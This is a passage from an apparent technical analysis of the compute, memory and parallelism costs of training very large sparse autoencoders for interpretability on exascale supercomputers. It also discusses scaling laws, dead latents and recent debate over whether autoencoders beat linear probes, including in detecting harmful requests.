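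On Frontier, the measured ratio is twice the ratio of the peaks because HPL reaches only 36% of the FP64 matrix peak (derived). The general vector units have half that peak, and using their peak instead would give a ratio of 8, close to the measured 8.4. Operators also seem to use the vector rate when they count FP64 peaks. LLNL puts El Capitan's peak at 2.821 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, which matches the vector rate of about 61 TFLOP/s per card (derived).

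El Capitan's HPL-MxP score works out to 362 TFLOP/s per card, or 37% (both derived) of AMD's BF16 peak of 981 TFLOP/s. That is also below the 396 TFLOP/s implied by LLNL's half-precision figure, so the benchmark doesn't show which peak is right. It would be risky to base an estimate for El Capitan on AMD's peak and a high utilisation.

### Is the FP64 hardware wasted?

An autoencoder run needs no FP64 arithmetic. Chip area and power are limited, so FP64 circuits take up room that could hold more 16-bit units, and a laboratory buying a machine only for autoencoders would be paying for circuits it never used. Nvidia's recent designs reflect this tradeoff. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that FP64 performance fell from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell, which includes the B200.

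However, a chip can be fast at both FP64 and BF16. The MI300A has almost twice the FP64 speed of the H100 and nearly the same BF16 speed. Every number format also uses much of the same GPU hardware, including the high-bandwidth memory, the caches and the links to other GPUs. Scientific simulations need high memory bandwidth too, which is one reason the balance points of the exascale cards suit training that needs it.

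The B200 is almost six times as fast as the MI250X in BF16 (derived), but only part of that gap can come from giving up FP64, because the MI250X came out about three years earlier. Frontier's age is probably a bigger handicap than its 64-bit units.

The argument about waste also matters more to a buyer than to a user. The Department of Energy has already paid for the FP64 units in its three machines, and leaving them idle during a training run doesn't slow the run down. A user needs to know whether training can keep the 16-bit units supplied with data.

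### Dense training keeps the arithmetic units busy

The two parts of a training step, the matrix multiplications and the optimiser's update of every weight, make very different demands on memory.

In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,072 latents, d = 3,584 and a batch of 4,096, each dense matrix multiplication has an arithmetic intensity of about 1,900 FLOP per byte. An MI250X needs 120 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed, and an H100 needs 295 (all derived).

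The optimiser does very little arithmetic. For each weight, Adam reads the weight, its gradient and two running averages, and writes back the weight and both averages. With 32-bit numbers, that is 7 × 4 = 28 bytes of memory traffic per weight at every step, however many tokens the batch contains. Adam normally updates even the weights of latents that were inactive throughout the batch, because the running averages still have to decay.

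A batch of B tokens requires 6B FLOP per weight in dense training and about B with ideal sparse kernels. The training program can start most updates only when the gradients are complete, so the time for the update is added to the time for the arithmetic:

time per weight ≈ FLOP ÷ peak speed + 28 bytes ÷ memory bandwidth.

For dense training on an MI250X with a batch of 4,096, the arithmetic takes 64 picoseconds per weight and the optimiser update takes 9. The update therefore lowers maximum utilisation only to 88% (derived).

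### Why sparse kernels need large batches

Sparse kernels cut the arithmetic to 11 picoseconds per weight, but the update still takes 9, so the GPU spends almost half its time moving optimiser data. The next table shows the highest utilisation the formula allows on each card if nothing else slows training. All its values are derived.

| GPU card | Dense, batch of 4,096 | Sparse kernels, batch of 4,096 | Sparse kernels, batch of 131,072 |
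|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 88% | 55% | 98% |
| Intel Max 1550 | 87% | 54% | 97% |
| AMD MI300A | 83% | 44% | 96% |
| Nvidia H100 | 75% | 33% | 94% |

With sparse kernels, the update and the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 3,400 tokens on an MI250X and 8,300 on an H100. A batch of 4,096 is therefore close to the balance point on Frontier's MI250Xs and well below it on an H100. The kernels still save time at that batch size, but on an MI250X they make a step only 3.8 times faster than dense training, instead of six times. At 131,072 tokens, the step is 5.9 times faster (all derived).

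These figures leave out the memory traffic from writing the gradients, reading the encoder's weights, and writing and rereading the encoder's output for every latent. Including it lowers the intensity of sparse training on the example autoencoder from 146 to about 116 FLOP per byte, just below the MI250X's balance point (derived).

Gemma Scope sets the parameter for Adam's first running average to zero, which makes that average equal to the current gradient. A program can therefore skip storing the average, reducing the traffic from 28 bytes per weight to 20. This raises the ceiling for sparse kernels on an MI250X with a batch of 4,096 from 55% to 63% (derived).

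Earlier projects typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 in most of their experiments, mainly to divide the work among many GPUs. At that size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 updates, compared with 9.8 million at a batch size of 4,096 (derived).

Fewer updates can affect the final error. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling, batch size made little difference to the final error as long as they adjusted the other settings, but it made a substantial difference when the compute budget was fixed. Their 16-million-latent run stopped before its error had levelled off, so the batch size that suited the hardware may not have been the best for the autoencoder.

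### Scattered reads and kernels for other GPUs

A FLOP count also omits the time sparse kernels spend reading memory. To rebuild one activation vector, the decoder fetches the weights of the k active latents, which may lie anywhere in memory. It does only about one FLOP per byte fetched, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

A rough estimate assumes that each of the four sparse operations reads d 16-bit numbers for each of the k active latents. The time for these reads, relative to the encoder's forward pass at peak speed, is

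(4k ÷ n) × the chip's balance point.

With k = 128 and n = 131,072, the sparse operations account for 0.4% of the FLOP but take 47% as long as the encoder on an MI250X and 115% as long on an H100. With 16,777,216 latents and the same k, they take less than 1% as long as the encoder on either GPU (all derived). Scattered reads are therefore a serious problem for autoencoders of moderate width but a minor one for the widest. Caches can reduce the time these reads take when many tokens in a batch share the same latents.

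The layout of the weights also matters because GPUs fetch memory in blocks, so a read is efficient only if the numbers needed are side by side. Gao and colleagues stored the decoder matrix transposed, which puts all the weights of one latent next to each other. They also wrote kernels that combine several operations, to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

A team on Frontier or Aurora could not count on the same performance from these programs. Gao and colleagues mention that one further improvement would require changes to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, which suggests they tuned their system for Nvidia hardware. AMD and Intel GPUs have different cache sizes and run threads in groups of different sizes, so a kernel that works well on an H100 may need a new layout. Dense multiplication is less risky because each vendor supplies a tuned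 library for it.

Sparse kernels can save time even if they use the hardware inefficiently. If dense training ran at 50% of peak, sparse kernels would finish sooner as long as they exceeded 8% of peak, or 10% against a dense program that uses only 10nd FLOP per token (derived). A team could therefore start with dense multiplication and switch once its sparse kernels exceed that threshold.

### The memory needs of a 16-million-latent autoencoder

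OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder is a good test of whether a very wide network fits on these machines. The calculation below assumes d = 12,288, which gives 412 billion weights. It also assumes a batch of 131,072 and 512 GPUs, one for each shard that Gao and colleagues used. On Frontier, that is 64 nodes, or 0.65% of the machine.

The pre-activations are the values the encoder computes for every latent before TopK discards most of them. The weight average is a smoothed copy of the weights. Gao and colleagues used one in all their experiments because it made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. All the sizes are derived.

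| Item | All 512 GPUs | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 32-bit | 1.65 TB | 3.2 GB |
| Gradients, 32-bit | 1.65 TB | 3.2 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 3.30 TB | 6.4 GB |
| Weight average, 32-bit | 1.65 TB | 3.2 GB |
| 16-bit copy of the weights for multiplication | 0.82 TB | 1.6 GB |
| Pre-activations, 16-bit | 4.40 TB | 8.6 GB |
| Activation vectors and reconstructions, 16-bit, a full set on each GPU | 3.30 TB | 6.4 GB |
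| Total | 16.8 TB | 33 GB |

Each of Frontier's GPUs has 64 GB of memory, so the autoencoder would fill about half the memory on its 64 nodes. With the other two vector lengths assumed earlier, 8,192 and 16,384, it would need about 25 and 41 GB per GPU (derived), so it would fit in all three cases.

The pre-activations take up more memory than any other item, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' remark that they use much of it. They grow with the batch, so the large batches that keep the arithmetic units busy also use more memory. A team short of memory could process the batch in several pieces and update the weights only after the last one.

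At 30% utilisation, 64 nodes would finish the 40 billion tokens in about six and a half days (derived), though the network might limit them to a lower speed.

### Why the usual ways of splitting a model fail

Large language models also exceed the memory of a single GPU, and engineers have several ways to split them across GPUs. Two common methods depend on the model having many layers, and Gao and colleagues found that neither applies to autoencoders.

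Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and the data pass from one stage to the next. A model with 100 layers could use up to 100 stages, but an autoencoder has only two layers and so at most two stages. Each would hold 206 billion weights (derived), which is still far too many for one GPU.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits each layer across the GPUs. Every GPU collects all of a layer's slices just before the layer runs and then discards the ones it doesn't own, so in a deep model it holds only one or two complete layers at a time. But each layer of the GPT-4 autoencoder is half the network and would take up 412 GB at 16 bits, more than six times the memory of a Frontier GPU (derived).

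Deep models can also hide much of their communication time, because the network can deliver the data for the next layer while the GPUs compute the current one. An autoencoder has only two layers, so there is little to overlap. Gao and colleagues hid the transfers from the CPU to the GPU and some of the encoder's communication, but the gain was small.

### How tensor sharding divides the latents

Tensor sharding splits each layer across the GPUs. In the GPT-4 autoencoder, each of 512 GPUs would own 32,768 latents, along with their encoder and decoder weights. If the GPUs all work on the same batch, a training step goes as follows:

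1. Each GPU receives all the activation vectors in the batch and computes the pre-activations of its own latents.
2. The GPUs exchange their largest values to find the k largest overall. Gao and colleagues limited this traffic by letting each shard pass on no more than twice its average share.
3. Each GPU computes the part of the reconstruction that comes from its own active latents, and the GPUs add up these parts.
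4. Each GPU uses the reconstruction error to calculate the gradients of its own weights, and then updates them.

Weights and their gradients stay on their GPU, apart from the small pre-bias vector that all latents share, so nearly all the network traffic comes from activation vectors and reconstructions. For a batch of 131,072, each set takes up 3.2 GB at 16 bits. Summing the parts of the reconstructions generates traffic of about twice their size, so each Frontier node receives about 9.5 GB per step if its eight GPUs share what arrives. That takes about 0.1 seconds at the full 100 GB/s. The arithmetic takes 1.8 seconds at 30% utilisation, so communication would add only about 5% to the step even if the two did not overlap (all derived).

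Aurora would need 43 nodes for the same 512 shards, counting each half of a card as one GPU, and each node has twice the network bandwidth (derived). So the network would be no more of an obstacle there.

Communication can take longer than arithmetic when a team adds data parallelism, the more common arrangement, in which full copies of the network process different tokens and combine their gradients after every step. With two copies of the GPT-4 autoencoder on 128 Frontier nodes, each node would exchange about 26 GB of gradients, which takes 0.26 seconds. The arithmetic would take 0.9 seconds for a batch of 131,072 tokens but only 0.03 seconds for a batch of 4,096, so with the smaller batch the GPUs would spend most of the step waiting for gradients (all derived). Gao and colleagues call large batches very important for reducing the overhead of running in parallel.

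### Why Gemma Scope used tensor sharding for wide autoencoders

Google DeepMind faced the same choice with much smaller networks. Lieberum and colleagues used as much tensor sharding as possible for every width above 16,384 latents, and *Gemma Scope 2* reports the same arrangement for its single-layer autoencoders. Data parallelism has to combine 2nd gradients per step, while tensor sharding combines B × d numbers of the reconstruction. The ratio is

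2nd ÷ (B × d) = 2n ÷ B.

With 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096, data parallelism combines 64 times as many numbers as tensor sharding (derived). Tensor sharding also lets each chip apply its share of the weights to the whole batch, and Lieberum and colleagues found that larger batches reduced traffic between the chip and its high-bandwidth memory.

Lieberum and colleagues used data parallelism instead for the narrowest autoencoders. The ratio is still 8 at that width (derived), but the time taken to transfer data from the host computer matters more. With tensor sharding, the host has to send every chip the whole batch, which takes longer than a narrow autoencoder's training step. Data parallelism sends each chip only its own part of the batch. They recommend just enough data parallelism to make the transfer slightly shorter than the training step.

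Frontier would probably not have this problem. Sending 4,096 vectors from Gemma 2 9B to a GPU takes about 1.6 milliseconds at 36 GB/s, while a training step with 16,384 latents on a node's eight GPUs takes about 6.3 milliseconds at 30% utilisation (both derived).

Most of Gemma Scope's autoencoders would fit on a single Frontier GPU. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of the 9B model needs 15 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, so each of a node's eight GPUs could train a separate one without exchanging gradients. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents needs 120 GB for the same data and would have to be split across several GPUs (both memory figures are derived).

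## How large could a dictionary grow before it outgrew an exascale machine?

A dictionary is the set of directions an autoencoder has learned, one for each latent. For a single site in GPT-4, training a dictionary of about four billion latents would take all of Frontier a year, and one of about six billion would no longer fit in its GPU memory. A billion latents would take about five weeks, and a trillion almost nine thousand years. These figures are all derived, and they extrapolate OpenAI's scaling laws far beyond the sizes OpenAI tested. It is also unclear how much researchers could learn about the model from a dictionary of that size.

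### How many latents might a full account need?

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied. They expect finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. They call that untenable and conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that mapping all the concepts in a frontier language model may take billions or trillions of latents.

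Nobody has measured how many latents a complete dictionary would need, but there is evidence that existing dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. They also searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with each name's frequency in the training text. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance of getting its own.

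A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Wider dictionaries also use some of their latents for finer versions of concepts that narrower ones already cover, so there may be no natural point at which a dictionary is complete. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

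### OpenAI's two scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's size or compute to its error. The fit for GPT-4 by Gao and colleagues, given earlier, is 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is compute. The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If GPT-4's pretraining took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as assumed earlier, the error would be 0.19 for the 16-million-latent run, 0.15 for the billion-latent run estimated below, and 0.11 for a trillion-latent run (all derived).

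This formula describes runs that reach the lowest error for a fixed budget, even if more training would still improve them. Gao and colleagues call that approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Researchers want good latents, and a wide autoencoder can reach a low error more easily than a narrow one without having better latents.

They therefore also trained autoencoders to convergence, the point where the error stops falling. The number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small. Because the compute per token is proportional to n, total compute for GPT-4 grows as

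n × n^0.65 = n^1.65.

Doubling the number of latents takes about 3.1 times as much compute, and multiplying it by ten takes 45 times as much (both derived).

For converged autoencoders, the error also depends on k, the number of latents active on each token. The fit for GPT-4 is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term, about 0.18 with k = 128, doesn't contain n, so adding latents cannot reduce it. The total error would be 0.23 for 16 million latents, 0.20 for a billion and 0.18 for a trillion (all derived), so a trillion latents would remove almost all of the error that adding latents can remove.

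Gao and colleagues did not expect such a floor at first, since a wide enough autoencoder can in principle rebuild any vector. They suspect that part of each activation vector is close to random noise. When they trained autoencoders with n latents on purely random vectors, the error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small activations of a similar length. Ten times as many latents would cut the error by 9% for random vectors and 45% for real activations (derived).

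### A billion latents and a trillion

The extrapolation starts from the 16-million-latent run, which used 40 billion tokens, and assumes vectors of 12,288 numbers and ideal sparse kernels:

tokens = 40 × 10⁹ × (n ÷ 16,777,216)^0.65

FLOP = 2 × n × 12,288 × tokens

The table converts the results at 30% utilisation. The memory row uses 22 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, a 16-bit copy, gradients, Adam's two running averages and an average of the weights. Every figure is derived except the width and tokens in the first column.

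| | 16.8 million latents | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 570 billion | 51 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Frontier node-hours | 10,000 | 8.5 million | 750 billion |
| Time on all of Frontier | 1 hour | 36 days | 8,700 years |
| Aurora node-hours | 6,100 | 5.1 million | 460 billion |
| Time on all of Aurora | 34 minutes | 20 days | 4,900 years |
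| Memory for weights and optimiser data | 9 TB | 541 TB | 541 PB |
| Share of Frontier's GPU memory | 0.2% | 11% | 107 times the total |

With a batch of 131,072 tokens, training a billion latents across the whole of Frontier would fill about a quarter of its GPU memory. That includes 262 TB for the encoder's outputs and about 6 GB on each GPU for the activation vectors and their reconstructions. A trillion latents would not fit, because the 16-bit weights alone would take up 49 PB, almost ten times Frontier's GPU memory. All the data stored for the weights during training would fill 80% of Frontier's disk-based file system (all figures derived).

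On Frontier, time limits dictionary size more than memory does. A year of computing on the whole machine would be enough for about 4.1 billion latents, while its memory could hold about 5.7 billion. On Aurora, the corresponding figures are 5.8 billion and 9 billion. All four figures are derived.

However, a typical INCITE award of 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier would be enough to train a dictionary of 180 to 270 million latents at one site (derived). That is at least ten times as many latents as OpenAI's dictionary has, but far fewer than the billions that might be needed.

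The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's claim about all layers. If GPT-4 had 96 layers, as GPT-3 does, training one autoencoder with 78 million latents for each layer would take as much compute as the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP assumed for pretraining (derived). With a billion latents per layer, the total would be 67 times the pretraining compute (derived). Running GPT-4 to extract activations would add only about 1% to the compute for a single autoencoder with a billion latents, if GPT-4 used as many parameters per token as GPT-3 (derived).

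### Why the extrapolation is fragile

The starting point is probably too low, because the 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence. It used 40 billion tokens, fewer than OpenAI's own scaling law would require at that width. All the larger estimates are based on this run, so they are probably too low as well.

The exponent is also uncertain because the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4. The noise arises because the researchers tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate. Their plot of converged GPT-4 autoencoders has axis labels at 10,000 and 100,000 latents. A billion latents is four orders of magnitude beyond the second label, and a trillion is seven.

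Gao and colleagues expect the token law to stop holding eventually. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, there is less training data per latent. The 16-million-latent run had about 2,400 training tokens per latent. A run with a billion latents would have 570 per latent, and one with a trillion would have only 51. These derived ratios show the trend rather than how often each latent trains, because most latents are inactive on most tokens but several are active at once.

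Templeton and colleagues suggest a rule under which compute grows faster. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, n, so compute grows as n². The table shows how much the choice of rule matters, using derived figures for the whole of Frontier at 30% utilisation.

| Growth of training tokens | 1 billion latents | 1 trillion latents |
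|---|---|---|
| As n^0.6, the GPT-2 small fit | 29 days | 5,000 years |
| As n^0.65, the GPT-4 fit | 36 days | 8,700 years |
| In proportion to n | 150 days | 410,000 years |

If training tokens grew in proportion to latents, a dictionary of a trillion latents would need 2.4 quadrillion tokens, about 170 times as many as Google used to train its largest Gemma 3 model (derived).

Utilisation could be lower than 30% on so many nodes. *Democratizing AI* reported 22% on 4,096 Frontier nodes, and at that rate the billion-latent run would take seven weeks instead of five (derived). GPT-4's vector length is also unknown, and a length of 8,192 or 16,384 would change the five-week estimate to 24 or 48 days (derived).

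The law may not carry over to newer models either. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With k fixed, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

Even with these uncertainties, training a dictionary with a trillion latents would take thousands of years under all three growth rules. A run with a billion latents could take weeks or months.

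### Many of the latents may be dead

More compute allows a larger dictionary, but some of its latents are dead, meaning they never activate. In Anthropic's three Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, the share of dead latents rose from 2% at one million latents to 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones (derived).

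OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million latents had 7% dead latents, which suggests that the problem comes from the training method and not from width itself. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents in tests without countermeasures. They removed most of them by adding the auxiliary loss described earlier and by starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights.

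At OpenAI's rate of 7% dead latents, a team would have to train about 1.08 billion latents to end up with a billion live ones, which would take 40 days on Frontier. At Anthropic's rate of 65%, it would have to train 2.9 billion, which would take about 200 days. These latent counts and training times are derived.

### Live latents may crowd onto a few concepts

An autoencoder can also waste live latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies concepts that a model represents as multidimensional shapes, called feature manifolds. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Two latents can describe a circle only roughly, and the loss keeps falling a little as more latents divide the circle into smaller arcs. An autoencoder may therefore lower its loss more by adding another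 arc to a common circle than by learning a rare new concept.

In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with m latents falls as m^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would find only about 126 times as many features (derived). In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were simple on-off features, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

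Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody has measured the true feature frequencies or shapes, but the case against it is fairly good. When they trained small autoencoders on hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss fell slowly. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a model expressed a concept more or less strongly, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic.

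They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope. If many latents shared one manifold, neighbouring latents would have almost identical decoder directions. Only 10 to 100 latents in some of the autoencoders were that close to another. In the one autoencoder they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, so the pairs were not sharing a manifold.

### How much of GPT-4 does the dictionary capture?

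Gao and colleagues found that with the 16-million-latent autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, where 0% is the language model's performance with the activation vector replaced by zeros and 100% is the intact model's performance. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare compute because zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

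The 10% figure comes from one unconverged run, and better training could raise it. Gao and colleagues found that predictions improved steadily as reconstruction error fell, with the number of active latents held fixed. But under both scaling laws, a billion latents would lower the error by only 0.03 to 0.04 while using about 850 times as much compute (derived).

Wider autoencoders did get better by other measures. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the language of a text, and tested whether a single latent could solve each one. Scores generally improved with width and during training. For the 16-million-latent autoencoder, such latents began to appear only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run. A wider autoencoder might need even more data before it learns anything useful. OpenAI also reports that many latents are hard to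 interpret because they activate with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seem to encode.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind group behind Gemma Scope, tested whether autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 others, with different datasets and jailbreaks.

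The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on labelled activation vectors. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one autoencoder latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

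A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original vectors, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. Its latents were still useful for revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets, which a classifier could have exploited.

This result and similar ones from other groups led Smith and colleagues to give fundamental autoencoder research lower priority. They still see autoencoders as useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspect the field has invested too much in them.

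In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) combined autoencoder-based classifiers with standard ones and found no combination that consistently beat the standard methods alone. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they leave open the possibility that a future form of autoencoder might be useful even if current ones are not.

### The replies, and evidence from 2026

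Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that Google DeepMind's experiment did not test the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. One of the DeepMind authors replied that the classification test was only one of several reasons for the change, and that the size of the gap was still evidence against autoencoders. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoder failed to find it.

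Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair from the start, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, and because a linear probe learns exactly the human definition in the labels, while the model's own concept may differ slightly. The commenter thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

In the same exchange, Marks observed that many people had valued autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Only a goal like that requires billions or trillions of latents. Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability is much more useful than approximate interpretability, and believes that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague version should be useful already. If he is right, existing dictionaries may be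 large enough for much interpretability work.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that a lower error means a better dictionary. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but nobody knows what share of the true features they found. Researchers have still put sparse autoencoders to practical use. Jing and colleagues, for example, used them to select training examples.

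### Designs that cost less

Smith and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with much less compute. If a dictionary only has to be useful and doesn't have to list the model's true concepts, some loss of accuracy may be tolerable.

Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both proposed mixtures of experts, which Mudide and colleagues' Switch autoencoders use. With 128 experts, running time on Frontier would fall by less than the 128-fold saving in FLOP, because Adam still updates every weight. At a batch of 131,072 and peak speed, a step would be about 31 times faster than with sparse kernels alone, even if those kernels also worked inside each expert. Under the n^1.65 law, that would allow a dictionary about eight times as wide for the same machine time (both figures are derived). The experts' weights would still need as much memory, and the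 Switch autoencoders' reconstructions were less accurate at equal width.

Sharing one autoencoder between neighbouring layers, as Ghilardi and colleagues did, saves less compute. Their 2.2-fold saving on Pythia 1B would let each autoencoder be about 1.6 times as wide for the same compute (derived). The method helps a team that wants to cover every layer, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a single very wide dictionary.

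*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) aims to save memory by fixing most of the decoder's weights at zero before training, in a different random pattern for each latent, and by using the same weights for the encoder and decoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, with seven nonzero weights per latent, its decoder had 293 times fewer learned values than an ordinary autoencoder's, and this autoencoder kept 84% of the ordinary one's score for preserving the model's predictions.

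OpenAI's autoencoder reached 98.2% on the same scale, so there could be a serious loss despite the 84% score. The experiments were also small, with the main one using 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens.

If the same proportion of weights were enough for GPT-4, each latent would have about 42 nonzero weights, and a trillion latents would need roughly 0.9 PB for weights and optimiser data, less than a fifth of Frontier's GPU memory. Memory for the encoder's outputs would then be the limit. At 16 bits they take up 2 TB per token, so the whole machine could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Computing time would fall only if the program skipped the zeros efficiently, and even a full 293-fold reduction would leave about 30 years of work for all of Frontier (all figures derived).

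Briefly fine-tuning an existing dictionary avoids the need to train a new one. Smith and colleagues adapted Gemma Scope autoencoders to conversations and compared them with autoencoders trained from scratch on the same kind of data. They found little systematic difference on the harmful-request task, and recommend fine-tuning as the default because it is easier. They did not report how much compute it saved. Reinitialising some latents to make room for new concepts did not clearly help on that task, and by one measure made the dictionary harder to interpret.
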